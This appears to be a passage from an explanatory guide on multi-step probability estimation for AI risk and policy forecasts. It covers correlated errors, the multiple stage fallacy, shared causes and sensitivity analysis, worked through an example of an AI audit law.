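Errors in the same direction accumulate, while errors in different directions partly offset each other. An error of 10 points in 80 is a relative error of 12.5 per cent. For small errors, the relative error of a product is roughly the sum of the relative errors of its factors, so five errors of this size in the same direction add up to about 5 × 12.5 = 62.5 per cent. Five independent errors of the same typical size produce an error of only about √5 × 12.5 = 28 per cent. With ten steps, the figures would be 125 and 40 per cent. Adding relative errors is a crude approximation when they are this large, but errors in the same direction still grow much faster than independent ones as the chain gets longer.

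A single expert who is too hopeful about regulation in general will make this kind of shared error. Carlsmith's revision shows how small the individual changes can be. Raising the probabilities of his first five premises from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40 per cent to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent would double his overall estimate, and few readers would object to any one of those changes.

Recalibration has a similarly large effect. The slope of 0.6 from the earlier example lowers each 80 per cent probability to 70 per cent and the chance of all five events to 16 per cent. After 20 seed questions, though, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 1.2, which puts the chance of all five between 3 and 42 per cent.

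### Do long chains make estimates too low?

Critics of multi-step estimates call their objection the multiple stage fallacy. Part of it is that people hesitate to give very high probabilities. If five events each have a 95 per cent chance but the expert gives each only 90, the estimated chance that all five happen is 59 per cent instead of 77. With ten events, it is 35 per cent instead of 60. An analyst could therefore make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

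Experts may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If developers have already given auditors full access, for example, they are probably more willing than usual to fix what the auditors find.

The outcome may also happen in a way the chain leaves out. If the agency fails to issue its rules, for example, a whistleblower might still reveal the audit's findings and prompt the developer to fix a flaw. Carlsmith therefore calls the result of his six premises a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe. Murray and colleagues' models allow a "leak" term for such routes, but the team set it to zero for simplicity.

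Carlsmith replies that estimating the conclusion directly can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to go wrong. Some outcomes do require many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't prove that another is better. To check his answer, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of things going well instead of badly. He doubts this helped much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

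The superforecasters also gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply 2.4 per cent, more than twice their answer for the six premises. This doesn't settle the matter, because the AGI questions allowed 130 more years for the catastrophe and defined the technology differently.

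Both sides have a point, so a lone expert should estimate the outcome directly before building the chain, then explain any large difference between that estimate and the chain's result. The number of steps should depend on the evidence. Murray and colleagues stop dividing a step when dividing it further would add more error than it removes, typically because data exist for the step as a whole. For example, there is a base rate for the passage of bills, and separate guesses about committees, floor votes and signatures could easily be less accurate.

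### One election can change every factor

The five steps after an audit law share a cause, because the presidential election of November 2028 could affect all of them. A supportive administration might write strict rules and punish developers that refuse access, while a hostile one might do neither. Suppose the two are equally likely, and each step has a 95 per cent chance under the first and a 65 per cent chance under the second. The average is 80 per cent, as before. If the steps are otherwise independent, the chance of all five is

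0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ = 44 per cent

and not 33. The expert went wrong by answering 80 per cent every time. Once the first event has happened, a supportive administration is more likely than before, at 59 per cent, so the second event deserves 83 per cent. The next three deserve 85, 88 and 90.

Dependence has the opposite effect on the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If all 18 catastrophes always happened together, that chance would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their panel for this combined probability, and they warn against reading the 18 results as if they gave it.

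Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They write that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. But a model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 possible correlations and ten have 45. Estimating all of them may add more uncertainty than it removes.

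A lone expert can avoid estimating correlations by asking about the shared cause directly. For the audit chain, this takes one probability for the election and two for each step, eleven in all. Adding a second cause, such as a major AI accident before 2029, would require four probabilities for each step, so it is best to include only the one or two causes that matter most and name the others in the text.

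### Which factor deserves a second expert?

An expert who can't recruit a panel may still persuade a colleague to answer one or two questions. Sensitivity analysis can help identify which questions are worth asking. The expert gives a low and a high value for each factor, then recalculates the result with one factor changed at a time. Suppose the expert's revised best guesses for the five steps, shown below, multiply to 32 per cent.

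| Step | Best guess | Low to high | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules issued in time | 80% | 60–90% | 24–36% |
| A firm qualifies | 90% | 80–95% | 29–34% |
| A developer gives access | 70% | 35–90% | 16–41% |
| The audit finds a serious flaw | 80% | 70–90% | 28–36% |
| The developer fixes it | 80% | 50–95% | 20–38% |

Access accounts for 53 per cent of the total variance and the qualification of firms for 2 per cent, if the errors are independent and each step's share is proportional to the square of its spread in the last column. Averaging in a colleague's estimate, with errors correlated at 0.4, reduces a step's variance by 30 per cent. This would lower the total variance by about 16 per cent if done for access, but by less than 1 per cent if done for the qualification of firms. The ideal colleague would have audited technology companies, because someone who specialises in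 Congress may know little about how auditors get access.

This method relies on the expert's own ranges. If these are too narrow, the analysis may miss the factor the expert understands least. Murray and colleagues therefore also recommend finding which disagreement between experts changes the result most. A lone expert could ask a colleague for quick guesses on all five steps, swap them in one at a time, and discuss only the step where the result changes most.

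Changing one factor at a time also can't show the effect of a bias shared by all five best guesses. Lowering them all by 5 percentage points gives an overall probability of 23 per cent, and raising them all by 5 gives 44 per cent. That range is wider than the range for any single step except access, so the expert should report it too.

Some conclusions remain valid even if the expert is too optimistic or too pessimistic. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that differences in people's general optimism make their absolute estimates hard to compare but affect relative estimates less. Suppose one policy would raise the chance of access from 70 to 90 per cent, and another would raise the chance of a fix from 80 to 90 per cent. The first policy multiplies the overall chance by 1.29 and the second by 1.13, whatever the probabilities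 of the other three steps. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two models can give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same policies in the same order.

### What a lone expert should publish

The workshop participants wanted to know what each number in a risk model depends on. They recommended a record of every assumption, with the evidence for it and the modeller's confidence in it, so that others can see which numbers to revisit when something changes. They generally preferred to update a model after important events and not just on fixed dates. For the audit law, an expert's published entry might look like this:

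| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | The full resolution criteria, with the deadline of 31 December 2027 |
| Date of the estimate | 5 December 2026, with all earlier estimates and their dates |
| The expert's own number | 30% |
| Recalibrated number | 20% if corrected towards a base rate of 10%, or 38% if corrected towards 50% |
| Range | 20–38% |
| Reasons | Base rate of 10%, raised to 25% because OpenAI backs audits and to 30% because Illinois has an audit law |
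| Seed results | Of ten events given 90%, eight happened; of ten given 70%, six happened |
| Reasons to update | A committee vote, a sponsor dropping out, a serious AI accident |
| Interests | Whether the expert wants the law to pass, and any work for developers or campaign groups |

The entry should explain where the range comes from. Here it reflects only the choice between two corrections, and including uncertainty about the slope would widen it. Otherwise, readers might assume that the range has a 90 per cent chance of containing some true probability.

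Experts can't always publish all their reasons. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details only to trusted bodies, mainly because a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. Forecasts of legislation seldom pose that risk, but an expert may have learned something in confidence from a committee aide. The entry can then show, for instance, that private information raised the estimate from 25 to 30 per cent, without revealing what the aide said.

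If the expert calculated the number by multiplying several probabilities, they should publish each one and say whether the result is a best guess or a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues note that a lower bound can help an official compare policies but is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Carlsmith published all six of his probabilities, so readers who disagreed with his forecast of AI progress could substitute their own number, as he encouraged them to do.
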